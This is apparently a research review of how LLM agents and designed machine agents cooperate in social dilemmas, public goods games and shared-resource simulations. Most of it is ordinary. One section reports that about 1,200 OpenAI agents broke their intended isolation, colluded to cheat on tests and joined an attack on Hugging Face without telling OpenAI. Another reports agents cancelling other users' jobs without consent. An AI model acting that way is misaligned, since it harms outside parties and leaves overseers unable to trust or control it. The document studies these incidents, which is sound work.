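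| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

All the models except Grok gave roughly 20 units at every risk level above zero. People respond much more to the risk. In earlier research using these rules, groups of people met the target half the time at 90% risk and never at 10%.

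A very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid even a 10% chance of losing everything. But neither caution nor concern for the group can explain paying when the risk is zero, because the payment then helps nobody. Four of the five models still paid at zero risk. GPT-5.6 Luna didn't, but it gave its usual amount whenever there was any risk.

Some agents wasted contributions in ways the success rates don't show. Grok's groups always reached the target, but kept contributing afterwards. Qwen's agents typically gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. This left the pool at about 108 units, 90% of the target, so they still faced the catastrophe.

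The prompt may have produced the cooperation, since it called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target, and hinted twice at an equal split. However, removing the hints didn't reduce any model's contributions, and most models still contributed at zero risk when the wording was neutral. Adding that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff" did make a difference. The table shows the average number of units each player gave, with neutral wording throughout.

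| | Zero risk, no goal stated | Zero risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the selfish goal, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing when it gained them nothing, but they returned to the fair share when the risk was 10%. Only Luna came close to payoff-maximising behaviour at both low and high risk. Huynh and colleagues didn't test a goal about the group's payoff, so it isn't clear whether the models needed a selfish goal to stop wasting money or whether any explicit goal would have been enough.

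Ignorance isn't the main problem either. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and Luna could mostly identify which of the two plans, paying the fair share or paying nothing, had the higher expected payoff, and they changed their answer as the risk changed. Yet when they played, they contributed about the same amount regardless. (Qwen and Grok mostly answered that keeping the money paid more, and contributed anyway.)

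### Playing with fixed partners

Huynh and colleagues also placed single copies of each model with five scripted partners. If the partners never give anything, the group cannot reach the target, because one player can give at most 40 units. If they always give 4, they fill the pool by themselves in six rounds. A payoff maximiser that knew how its partners would play would give nothing in either case.

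No model consistently played the best response. Across 1,000 games with scripted partners, the models played perfectly in 186, and in all of those the best response was also the fair share. The count slightly overstates the failure, because the models didn't know that their partners were scripts and had some reason to be generous in the early rounds while they found out.

Giving after the outcome is settled cannot be justified in the same way. At that point Claude, Gemini and Luna gave about 1 unit or less per game, but Qwen gave 8 to 12 and Grok 11 to 16. Some of this giving may have resulted from arithmetic errors, because the prompt listed past contributions without adding them up.

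Except for Grok, the models adjusted what they gave to their partners' conduct far more than to the level of risk, as an agent with a norm of fairness might. Across the games with partners who always gave the same amount, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in what each of these models gave. The level of risk, including its interaction with the type of partner, explained at most 5%, whereas for a perfect payoff maximiser it would have explained half.

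When agents give exactly their fair share, the group also misses its target if one partner gives less. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target of 120, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, since five players giving 20 and one giving 18 make 118. Groups made up mostly of Claude or Grok could cover a Qwen agent's shortfall because they gave more than they had to, though the extra is wasted when no one falls short. A single Grok agent was usually enough to rescue five Qwen agents.

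### Which models users would copy

An agent that gives less than the others in its group always ends up with more than they do, whether or not the group succeeds. If a group misses the target by 2 units when the risk is 90%, a Gemini agent that gave 20 can expect to keep 2.0 units, and a Qwen agent that gave 18 can expect to keep 2.2. The Qwen agent keeps more even though its smaller contribution caused the group to miss the target.

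Huynh and colleagues simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to models that earned more. With a population of six agents, all playing in the same game, Qwen became the most common model at every risk level they tested. At 90% risk, the models that this process favoured reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random.

With 30 agents in randomly drawn groups of six, Gemini won at risks of 50% and 90%. Some Gemini agents played in groups without Qwen and kept 20 units each, so users comparing results across groups could see that Gemini was doing well. The switch to Gemini happened with as few as seven or eight agents, but the winners could change when the pressure to copy was weak or when one of the five models was missing.

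Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a gloomier result from larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy for a game and then write it as a short program. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that put the group first, using words such as "altruistic" and "collective", and half asked for a selfish one. The models wrote 9,216 programs, which a developer could read and reject before deployment.

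The researchers then simulated 512 users who copied the models and attitudes of those who earned more. The games were a public goods game with a multiplier of 2, a threshold game in which half of the players had to contribute, and a game with a shared resource that regrew. The table shows how the population ended up. An efficiency of 0% means the lowest total payoff the rules allow, and 100% means the highest.

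| | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Users with collective prompts, groups of 4 | Users with collective prompts, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| **Threshold** | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| **Shared resource** | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

This is compatible with Huynh and colleagues' finding that a larger population favoured the cooperative model. They kept the groups at six, whereas Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups and kept the population at 512. In both studies, cooperation lasted better when groups were small compared with the population. Random groups of 64 all contain much the same mix of agents, so a selfish program nearly always outearns the cooperative ones around it. Groups of 4 differ a lot, and some consist entirely of cooperators that do very well.

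In the threshold game, the total payoff is highest when exactly half of the players contribute. Groups made up entirely of collective programs did worse than evenly mixed groups because too many agents contributed.

### Fisheries and energy reserves

When a resource regrows, a selfish agent can gain by holding back, so more reasoning could produce more restraint. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, which tests this with five copies of a model that share a lake, a pasture or a river. In a version described in *Theory of Scene* (2026), the resource holds up to 100 units, collapses below 5 and doubles each round up to its limit, as the Kantian agents' fishery does. Five agents can each take 10 units per round from a full stock indefinitely, but if each takes 20, the stock is gone after one round.

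In 2024 tests, even the best language model kept the shared resource from running out in fewer than 54% of runs, and only the largest models ever did so. Agents did much better when they could talk to each other.

A universalisation prompt, based on the question "What if everybody does this?", also helped. It sounds like the Kantian reasoning of *homo moralis*, but the wording in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) also tells each agent the most that everyone can take without shrinking the stock. That number would be just as useful to an agent that cares only about its own catch over the coming year. The prompt may therefore have helped agents more with arithmetic than with moral reasoning. *Theory of Scene* leaves it out for a similar reason, because it would do the agents' reasoning for them.

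Later work fits this reading. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven et al., 2025) found that older models benefited a lot from an explicit limit, while newer ones also coped well when the limit was only implied. Models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Li and Shirado found the opposite in public goods games, and the difference between the games can explain this. Careful reasoning favours free-riding in a single public goods round because it gives the highest payoff, but favours restraint in a fishery because an empty lake yields nothing.

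Reasoning doesn't always preserve a shared resource, though. In the simulated energy reserve from the first section, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 draw on the reserve for 24 rounds. Together, the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round more than they could supply themselves. They kept the reserve healthy when it could regrow by up to 13.75 or 11 kilowatt-hours a round, but ran it down when the maximum was 10 or 9.17.

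In the scarcest condition, the agents emptied the reserve almost completely in 29 of 30 runs. They could have avoided this by switching off flexible equipment. Because they didn't, they had to take emergency electricity from the grid, more than 93% of it in the second half of the run. Raising the models' reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10% but did not clearly improve results for GPT or Grok.

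The agents mostly met their present needs. Their behaviour doesn't look like that of a patient payoff maximiser, which would have kept the reserve going, or of an agent with a norm of restraint. They may have failed to find a sustainable amount to take, since they had to work it out for themselves and couldn't talk or see what the others had taken.

Even agents that can govern themselves can fail under extreme scarcity. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of GovSim in which five agents run their own fishery and can fine each other, move resources between members and expel someone. When fish were abundant, self-government added 22.5 percentage points to the share of runs in which all five survived. When the lake couldn't feed all five, this advantage disappeared. Longer reasoning and resources saved in advance both helped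 somewhat.

### One agent for each user

In these tests, every agent has the same role and the rules are a few lines long. Paliskara and colleagues used scenarios closer to office work and compared a single agent serving all the users with a team of agents, one for each user. The scenarios included the overnight budget described in the first section, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a fully booked clinic with urgent patients, and a group of personal assistants sharing an order or a booking.

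The table shows results for three of these settings. The budget and code queue figures are percentages of the best possible value. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient each one displaced.

| | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
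| **Overnight budget** | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| **Code queue** | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| **Clinic** | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the personal assistant setting, each scenario contained one particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

Greed explains little of how these agents behave. On the overnight budget, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took any action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often gave an urgent patient a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The personal assistants usually sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often completed the order before reading its messages, so it had the request in view only about half to two-thirds of the time.

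On the overnight budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Some jobs had to be dropped, and a team of agents that deferred to each other might not decide which ones.

The most effective remedies were practical. In the clinic, Opus 5's teams rose from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent, when they were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. On the overnight budget, the Claude teams beat the single agent when a team lead ranked jobs by value and there were four or eight users, but not sixteen. For the personal assistants, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed succeeded when checkout was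 blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when they were run again without that change.

Ezaki and colleagues found an even simpler remedy for agents that crowd onto the same server, which was to give each agent a different number without explaining what it was for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this was enough to spread requests across both servers and complete more jobs. The agents were no longer identical, but they had no new incentive or norm.

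### Agents that gave up their own task

A very different failure occurred in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents working on separate security tests found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Three outside researchers investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that some of these agents risked failing their own tests to get information for the others, which a payoff maximiser that counted only its own test result would not do.

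Several volunteers sacrificed less than it sounds, because they believed that they had already spoiled their own chances. Other agents also put them under heavy pressure. The group wanted to cheat on the tests, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that only a handful considered telling OpenAI what was going on, and none did. Like the sellers who kept prices high, the agents cooperated with each other at outsiders' expense.

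It is uncertain why the agents did this. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three suggestions from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Developers train models to be agreeable, so the models may give in when other agents insist. They may be imitating the solidarity and self-sacrifice in human writing. Or training may have rewarded groups of agents for a shared result, in which case an agent could have earned more reward by giving up its own score.

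The first two suggestions describe learned habits, while the third is that the agents pursue a team payoff where none exists. Researchers could tell these apart by varying the benefit to the group and the pressure from other agents separately. Agents that care about the group's result should respond mainly to the benefit, and agreeable ones mainly to the pressure.

### Why some studies find cooperation and others defection

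Huynh and colleagues' models kept contributing even when there was nothing to gain. Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, and most of them defected almost every time unless they had a mechanism such as a contract. The experiments differed in several ways that affect the outcome, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

One difference between the games is whether they suggest a fair answer. With a target of 120 units, six players and ten rounds, an equal split is 2 units per player per round, and Gemini kept arriving at this number even after the researchers had deleted every hint. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no target to divide, but it has a well-known solution, to defect, which a model has probably seen many times in training. The energy reserve had neither an obvious fair share nor an easy selfish answer, and the agents gradually overused it.

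The stated goal also affects how much agents cooperate. Adding one sentence about cash to the prompt cut Claude Haiku 4.5's contributions at zero risk from nearly half its money to almost nothing. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, programs written by the same model contributed in 68% of possible situations when it was told to write a collective strategy and in 8% when it was told to write a selfish one. A model could therefore look like a steady cooperator in one paper and a steady defector in another. Some models respond much less to the stated goal, including Grok 4.20, and GPT-4o when Lu and colleagues told it to be selfish.

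Differences between generations of models are harder to interpret because newer models are also more likely to reason at length. GPT-4o cooperated in nearly every experiment, including some where cooperating made no sense. Later reasoning models defect more often in single games, but they haven't simply become more selfish. Those that de Melo and colleagues tested tended to give their partner's strategy more weight than older models did, and they always cooperated in the game with no dilemma. They seem to respond more to the situation. Being newer doesn't guarantee this, though, since some models released in 2026 paid even when the risk was zero.

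On balance, many current models have learned to act fairly by default, but they move towards maximising their payoff when the prompt asks for it or when they reason about a game whose selfish strategy is easy to find. Few are consistently fair or consistently payoff-maximising. If six copies of a model share a cost equally in a test, the developer still knows little about what the model will do for a real user, who may well tell it to get the best possible deal. The developer would learn much more from a few extra runs with that instruction, with less cooperative partners and with the risk set to zero.

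## Populations that mix designs, and people with machines

An agent that does well among copies of itself may do badly among agents of other designs. The egoists in Bazzan and colleagues' simulation earned more than the altruists in their group, and when simulated users copied whichever language model earned most, stingy models often spread. Many groups will also include people. Paiva, Santos and Santos (2018) proposed in *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents* that a carefully designed minority of artificial agents might tip such a mixed society towards cooperation. Researchers have since explored the idea in computer models.

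In most of these models, the machines follow a fixed rule, while the simulated people tend to copy whoever earns more, as in the evolutionary models from the first section. In the usual formula, a person copies someone who earned d points more than they did with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how closely people follow payoffs. If β is 5, they copy a player who earned 1 point more 99% of the time. If β is 0.1, they copy almost at random, 52% of the time when the other player earned 1 point more and 48% of the time when that player earned 1 point less.

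Machines can therefore influence people in two ways. People may copy them, and their presence may change how much cooperation and defection earn.

*The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) defends the fixed rule by arguing that companies want to guarantee what a product will do, and that letting it learn while in use may be expensive or dangerous. The simulated people are harder to defend, and the models are better at showing what payoffs favour than at forecasting what people will do. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) acknowledges that emotions, social norms and biases also affect people's behaviour. Real people often can't see what others earn. Most of the models also assume that people treat a machine like anyone else. People did so in a public goods experiment reported in *Bounded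 Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), but other experiments have found a machine penalty, where people cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine.

### Machines that mimic a player

Hintze and Adami studied a public goods game in groups of five. Each member contributes 1 unit or nothing, and the pool is worth r times what went into it. Their simulation works as follows:

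1. Each of 1,024 simulated people has a probability of contributing, which starts at 50%.
2. Each person plays five games as the central player of a group. Machines replace a share ρ of the four partners.
3. Only the central player's score counts. People with higher scores leave more copies of themselves in the next generation.
4. Now and then a copy gets a new, random probability of contributing. The process runs for 10,000 generations.

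Without machines, players benefit from contributing only if r is at least 5, the size of the group. Hintze and Adami wanted to know which machines would lower that threshold.

Machines that always contribute leave it at 5, because they make the pool larger but a free-rider gets the same share of the extra money as a contributor. People who earned more by free-riding before the machines joined still do.

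Machines that the central player controls don't lower it either. In this version, each person has a second probability, which sets how often the machines in the group contribute and evolves along with the first. People came to make their machines contribute while contributing nothing themselves, because the machines' contributions did not come out of people's own scores. If they had, people would have had no more reason to let the machines contribute than to do so themselves.

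The third kind of machine copies the central player's own probability of contributing. If that player contributes, on average ρ × 4 machines do so too, and the pool receives 1 + 4ρ units instead of 1. The player gets back a fifth of r times that amount, so contributing pays if

r ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ).

The threshold falls from 5 to 2.5 with one mimic among the four partners, to 1.67 with two, and to 1 with four, which removes the dilemma. The simulations matched the formula.

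Mimics can give a selfish player a reason to contribute, as the Kantian term does for *homo moralis*. *Homo moralis* acts as if others would do the same, while a selfish player among mimics has some partners who actually will. In the four-player game from the first section, where the pool is doubled, a contributor breaks even if one of the three partners is a mimic. The moral weight that *homo moralis* needs in the same game is also one-third.

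The result depends on all the mimics copying the same person. If a group has three people and two machines, and each machine copies one of the three at random, a person who contributes adds only two-thirds of a machine's contribution on average, and the threshold is 3 instead of 1.67. By the same calculation, the threshold under random copying always equals the number of people in the group. Mimics should therefore work best where each person deals mostly with machines. They also have to predict the person's choice, and Hintze and Adami assume that they do so perfectly.

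### Unconditional help or reciprocity

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compares similar designs in a prisoner's dilemma played once. "Samaritan" machines cooperate with everyone. "Discriminatory" machines can tell what their partner is about to do and cooperate only with cooperators, so they are reciprocators. A third kind always defects.

Suppose that cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives its partner 2, as in the guilt models. Samaritans give 2 points to cooperators and defectors alike, so a cooperator still earns 1 point less than a defector, however many Samaritans there are. Reciprocators give 2 points only to cooperators. If they make up a share α of the population, a cooperator gains an average of 2α points from them and loses 1 by cooperating, so it earns more than a defector when reciprocators are more than half the population. If cooperating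 gave the partner 4 points, reciprocators would need to be more than a quarter of the population.

Samaritans should therefore achieve nothing if people respond only to payoffs, but people can also copy the machines. The table, calculated from Booker and colleagues' equations, shows what share of a large, well-mixed population must be machines before everyone cooperates.

| β | Chance of copying a player 1 point better off | Samaritans needed | Reciprocators needed |
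|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 50% |

A few Samaritans, agents that always cooperate, are enough to spread cooperation when people barely respond to payoffs, because people copy them and they never copy anyone. Almost no number of them is enough when people respond strongly. Reciprocators always do what the person they meet does, so in this model they set no example and influence people only through payoffs.

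Booker and colleagues conclude that Samaritan machines suit slow-moving societies and reciprocating machines suit fast-moving ones. The case for Samaritans is weaker than it sounds, because people in slow-moving societies copy others almost at random and would pick up defection just as readily from machines that always defect. The model therefore doesn't show that generosity persuades people to cooperate.

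The reciprocators have a weakness too, because they must judge their partners correctly. If they misjudge one partner in ten, the share needed rises from 50% to 62.5%. A public record could supply the information they need. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, machines that favour partners with good reputations can trigger large-scale cooperation.

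Cooperative bots can even reduce cooperation when players meet only their neighbours. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, placed bots on a grid where each player had eight neighbours and people followed payoffs closely. When the temptation to defect was small, people without bots kept up some cooperation by forming clusters, as in Nowak and May's model. Adding bots broke up these clusters, because a defector surrounded by bots earns more than the cooperators nearby, so its neighbours copy it. When the temptation was too large for cooperation to survive without bots, adding them helped only slightly, and people cooperated less than 10% of the time even when half the players were bots.

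The bots did help in one version of the model, where each player had a probability of cooperating and its payoff depended on the move it actually made. A bot that cooperated 90% of the time sometimes defected and earned a lot in that round. A neighbour might then copy the bot's 90% probability of cooperating, so bots that occasionally defected worked better than bots that always cooperated. But a real person who saw a bot profit from defecting would be unlikely to conclude that it was best to cooperate 90% of the time.

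### When people make up for machines

In a threshold game, contributions beyond the threshold bring no further benefit, so people have a reason to adjust to what the machines give. Terrucha and colleagues modelled a collective-risk game with groups of six. Each player can contribute a tenth of its money, and if fewer than M players do so, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything. Some players are machines that contribute with a fixed probability, and the rest are simulated people drawn from a population of 100.

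Contributing costs a player 10% of their money, but saves 90% of it if the contribution makes the difference between failure and success. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of making that difference is above one in nine, and machines change that chance.

When groups of six need three contributors to meet a target, the share of people who give in a large population without machines settles at around 72%, because beyond that too many contributions are surplus. If three of the six players are machines that never give, all three people have to contribute. Once more than a third of people are giving, the others do better by giving too, until everyone gives. If the three machines always give, they meet the target on their own, and people have no reason to contribute. Terrucha and colleagues found this pattern when the risk was high. People made up for machines that gave little,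 and gave less when the machines gave a lot.

A harder target reverses the effect. Suppose five contributors are needed and a fifth of people currently give. Without machines, a person's contribution is decisive only if exactly four of the other five players give, which happens 0.6% of the time. With three machines that always give, only one of the other two people needs to give, and the chance of exactly one doing so is 32%. Giving now raises a person's expected payoff. Terrucha and colleagues found that several highly cooperative machines increased people's contributions at this target.

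Getting people to cooperate more is thus a different goal from helping groups succeed. When three machines always contribute and the target is three contributions, every group succeeds while the people give nothing. Groups also did well when the machines rarely gave and the risk was high, because people contributed instead. Groups did worse when the machines gave at rates in between. The more often machines give, the less a person's contribution matters, so people can stop contributing before the machines are reliable enough to replace them.

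Terrucha and colleagues point out that cooperation by machines may not be free, and they would prefer mechanisms that get people and machines to share the effort.

### Fair to machines but not to each other

*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) studies machines meant to make people fairer in the ultimatum game. Each simulated person has a share they offer when proposing and a smallest share they will accept when responding. If people copy higher earners and know nothing about each other's past, both shares fall towards zero, because proposers earn more by offering less and responders earn more by accepting whatever they get.

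The machines raise both the amount people offer and the minimum they accept. When responding, a machine is more likely to accept a larger offer, and in the main simulations it accepted offers of 25% half the time. When proposing, it estimates the least that the person will accept and offers that, so people who demand more get more. There were 100 people, and a tenth of each person's encounters were with machines.

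The population could end up in any of three states, depending on the numbers people started with:

- **Success.** People offer and accept roughly the share that the machines require. This is possible only if a machine's willingness to accept rises steeply around its standard.
- **Failure.** Offers and demands still fall to zero.
- **Unintended consequences.** People offer enough to satisfy the machines but demand more than other people offer.

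The simulated people make everyone the same offer and hold everyone to the same demand, even in the last state, which Cimpeanu and Stewart describe as fairness towards machines and selfishness towards other people. Unlike other people, the machines adapt to a high demand. Once people reject each other's offers anyway, they lose nothing by demanding still more, and they gain from the machines.

The third state is much worse for the people than one in which the machines fail to change anything, because there every pair still reaches a deal, however lopsided. In the third state, every encounter between two people ends with nothing for either, and these make up nine in ten encounters. One person cannot escape by changing a little, because a slightly larger offer is still less than the others demand.

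Cimpeanu and Stewart found that this unfair state disappears if the machines' standard is an equal split. A likely reason is that people who offer half meet both the machines' standard and each other's. More machines would also help, but with the standard at 25%, Cimpeanu and Stewart's formula implies that machines are certain to end the unfair state only if they take part in about 58% of a person's encounters.

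They also considered whether a machine should tell people that it is one. In the ultimatum game, disclosure could benefit the machine if it helped the machine judge what people would accept and did not change their behaviour too much. In a repeated game where players pay to help each other, disclosure usually made a successful strategy harder to find.

In both these roles, the machines responded to what people did. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) kept proposers and responders separate, as when one side is always the employer. It had 100 human proposers, who offered either 50% or 10%, and 100 human responders, who either insisted on 50% or accepted anything. The table shows how many machines it took to make both groups of people fair when people followed payoffs very closely.

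| Machine | Rule | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous proposer** | Always offers 50% | No number worked |
| **Strict responder** | Rejects 10% | About 58 |
| **Discriminating proposer** | Offers 50% only to responders who insist on it | About 8 |

Generous proposers fail because a responder that accepts any offer gets 50% from them and 10% from everyone else, so it has no reason to become stricter. Strict responders make low offers less profitable, and discriminating proposers make it profitable to insist on half.

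The most efficient machine therefore spreads fairness by paying less to people who ask for less, which many people would consider unfair in an employer. It also has to know in advance what each person will accept, and it is more sensitive to the payoffs than the other designs, because it needs a large gap between the fair and unfair offers.

### Learning agents that choose their partners

In the models so far, players can't avoid anyone. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), agents pick their partners. Each agent learns from its own rewards rather than by copying others, and the model includes no simulated people.

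The study used a selfish learner and four moral learners (utilitarian, rule-based, equality and kindness) from the researchers' earlier work. It added an antisocial opposite for each moral type, such as an agent rewarded for defecting. Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each other type. In each of 30,000 rounds, every agent looked at the others' last moves, chose a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

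Cooperation reached about 70% in populations where most agents were utilitarian or kind, and about 60% where most were rule-based. The rule-based agents cooperated almost all the time, but they mostly chose partners that defected, including the agent rewarded for defecting and the one rewarded for lowering the pair's total payoff. These partners repeatedly exploited them, and rule-based agents earned the lowest payoffs of any type over all the populations.

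This behaviour fits their reward, which only penalises betraying a cooperator. An agent that always defects is the safest partner, because no move against it can break the rule. The rule covered how to treat a partner but not whom to choose, and the agents learned to use this gap. In a population dominated by their own type, they earned high moral rewards while giving large payoffs to the worst agents in the group. A designer could add a rule against choosing defectors, but an agent that can choose its situations may find other gaps.

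Earlier research found that partner choice could lead purely selfish learners to cooperate, because selfish agents prefer cooperative partners, so each has a reason to look cooperative. This pressure was much weaker in the mixed populations, where some agents did not mind defectors or even preferred them. Where selfish agents were the majority, most other types chose them about as often as they chose anyone else. The selfish agents often chose utilitarian ones, which keep cooperating with defectors.

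Selfish agents mostly learned to defect, except in the population dominated by equality learners, where they cooperated almost 40% of the time. Among utilitarians they also cooperated at first, but this fell to about 10%. Tennant and colleagues attribute the exception to the equality learners' own cooperation rate, which was also about 40%. That can't be the whole explanation, because utilitarians cooperated much more and had less effect on selfish agents. Equality learners get the most reward when both players make the same move, so they have a reason to match what they expect their partner to do. If they learned to do this even roughly, a selfish agent would have gained something by cooperating, as it does with a reciprocator.

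The equality learners often matched each other by defecting, so their population cooperated less overall than those dominated by the other moral types, although its outcomes were the most equal.

### What happens as the machines' share grows

The table compares the models in one game as the number of machines increases. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, played once with each partner, in which a cooperator gives up 1 point and the partner gains 2. People follow payoffs closely, and reciprocators cooperate with each other. A payoff maximiser always defects in this game. The figures are average points per encounter.

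| Machines' share | Payoff maximisers | Unconditional cooperators | Reciprocators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | People 0, machines 0 | People 0.2, machines −0.8 | People 0, machines 0.1 |
| **40%** | People 0, machines 0 | People 0.8, machines −0.2 | People 0, machines 0.4 |
| **60%** | People 0, machines 0 | People 1.2, machines 0.2 | People 1, machines 1 |
| **90%** | People 0, machines 0 | People 1.8, machines 0.8 | People 1, machines 1 |

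However large their share of the population, payoff maximisers give people no reason to cooperate, partly because the game is played once. If the same partners were likely to meet again, a payoff maximiser could do better by reciprocating and would belong in the last column. In the collective-risk game, it would contribute when its contribution was likely to be decisive, as Terrucha and colleagues' simulated people do.

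Machines that always cooperate raise people's earnings but don't make people cooperative. People earn more from them than from reciprocators, at the expense of the machines' owners. The owners would have a strong reason to switch to another design, especially early on, when the machines lose the most.

Reciprocators have no effect on people until they make up half of the population, and then everyone cooperates. A developer who judged them by a small trial would see no change in people's behaviour and might give up on them too early. But even in small numbers, reciprocators lose nothing and gain a little from meeting each other, so their share could grow gradually.

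This ranking assumes that people follow payoffs closely and that each contribution is worth the same. If people mostly imitate others, a 10% share of unconditional cooperators can achieve as much as a 50% share of reciprocators. If a group has to reach a difficult target, machines that give unconditionally can bring the group close enough to make people's contributions worthwhile. With reciprocators that wait for others to give, everyone could end up holding back.

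## Experiments with people and artificial partners

Most of the models in the previous section leave out the machine penalty, people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews the evidence and distinguishes between responding to what a partner does and feeling obliged to return its cooperation. The two usually go together when people interact with each other, but people can feel no obligation to a machine even when it plays tit-for-tat perfectly.

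An agent design that does well in simulations may do badly with people. Experiments can show which designs people cooperate with and, when people don't cooperate, whether it is because they want to exploit the machine or because they don't trust it.

### Bots that people took for humans

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that separated the effect of a machine's behaviour from the effect of its label. Each of 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one partner, which was a human for about half of them and a bot for the rest. In each group, the researchers told some people the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite.

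The bot ran a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. It evaluates strategies by comparing its own payoff with an "aspiration level", the expected payoff per round. This level starts at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. If the bot earns less than its aspiration level, it tries another strategy.

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% of rounds with humans, averaged across what they believed about their partner. Cooperation between people declined over the 50 rounds, while cooperation with bots stayed steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less with a partner they believed to be a bot, which cancelled the bots' advantage. Bots that people recognised as bots did worse than human partners for most of the game and caught up only because cooperation between people had fallen.

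The label did not clearly affect people's first move, but it did affect their second and third moves, even when the partner had behaved identically. People gave a supposed bot less credit for the same cooperation, as one would expect from the distinction between response and obligation.

People who cooperated more with the bots tended to earn more. Before another 190 people played a bot, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told them that data suggested they would be better off treating it as a human. These people behaved much like those who had not received this advice.

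The bot's own learning may have reduced cooperation further. Its aspiration level fell as people defected, and fell most when they knew it was a bot. A lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so a machine that learns from its payoffs can adapt to people's prejudice instead of overcoming it.

Designers could avoid the penalty by hiding that the partner is a machine, but that would deceive people. It is more useful to ask whether a machine can get people to cooperate when they know it is a machine.

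### Exploitation and distrust

Greed and fear, the two motives for defection in a prisoner's dilemma, can both produce a machine penalty. Someone who expects the machine to cooperate may take advantage of it, and someone who expects it to defect may defect first. The two motives call for different remedies, because a visibly kind machine reassures people who fear defection but is easy for greedy people to exploit.

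There is good evidence that people exploit artificial partners. The LMU university press release *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* describes prisoner's dilemma experiments in which people trusted artificial partners as much as human ones but betrayed them much more often. According to other researchers' summaries of this work, people also felt less guilt about exploiting a machine.

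Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, compared each person's decision with what that person expected the partner to do. When people played the game once, they cooperated equally with humans and artificial agents. When they played a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agents, and were more likely to defect when they expected an agent to cooperate than when they expected a person to.

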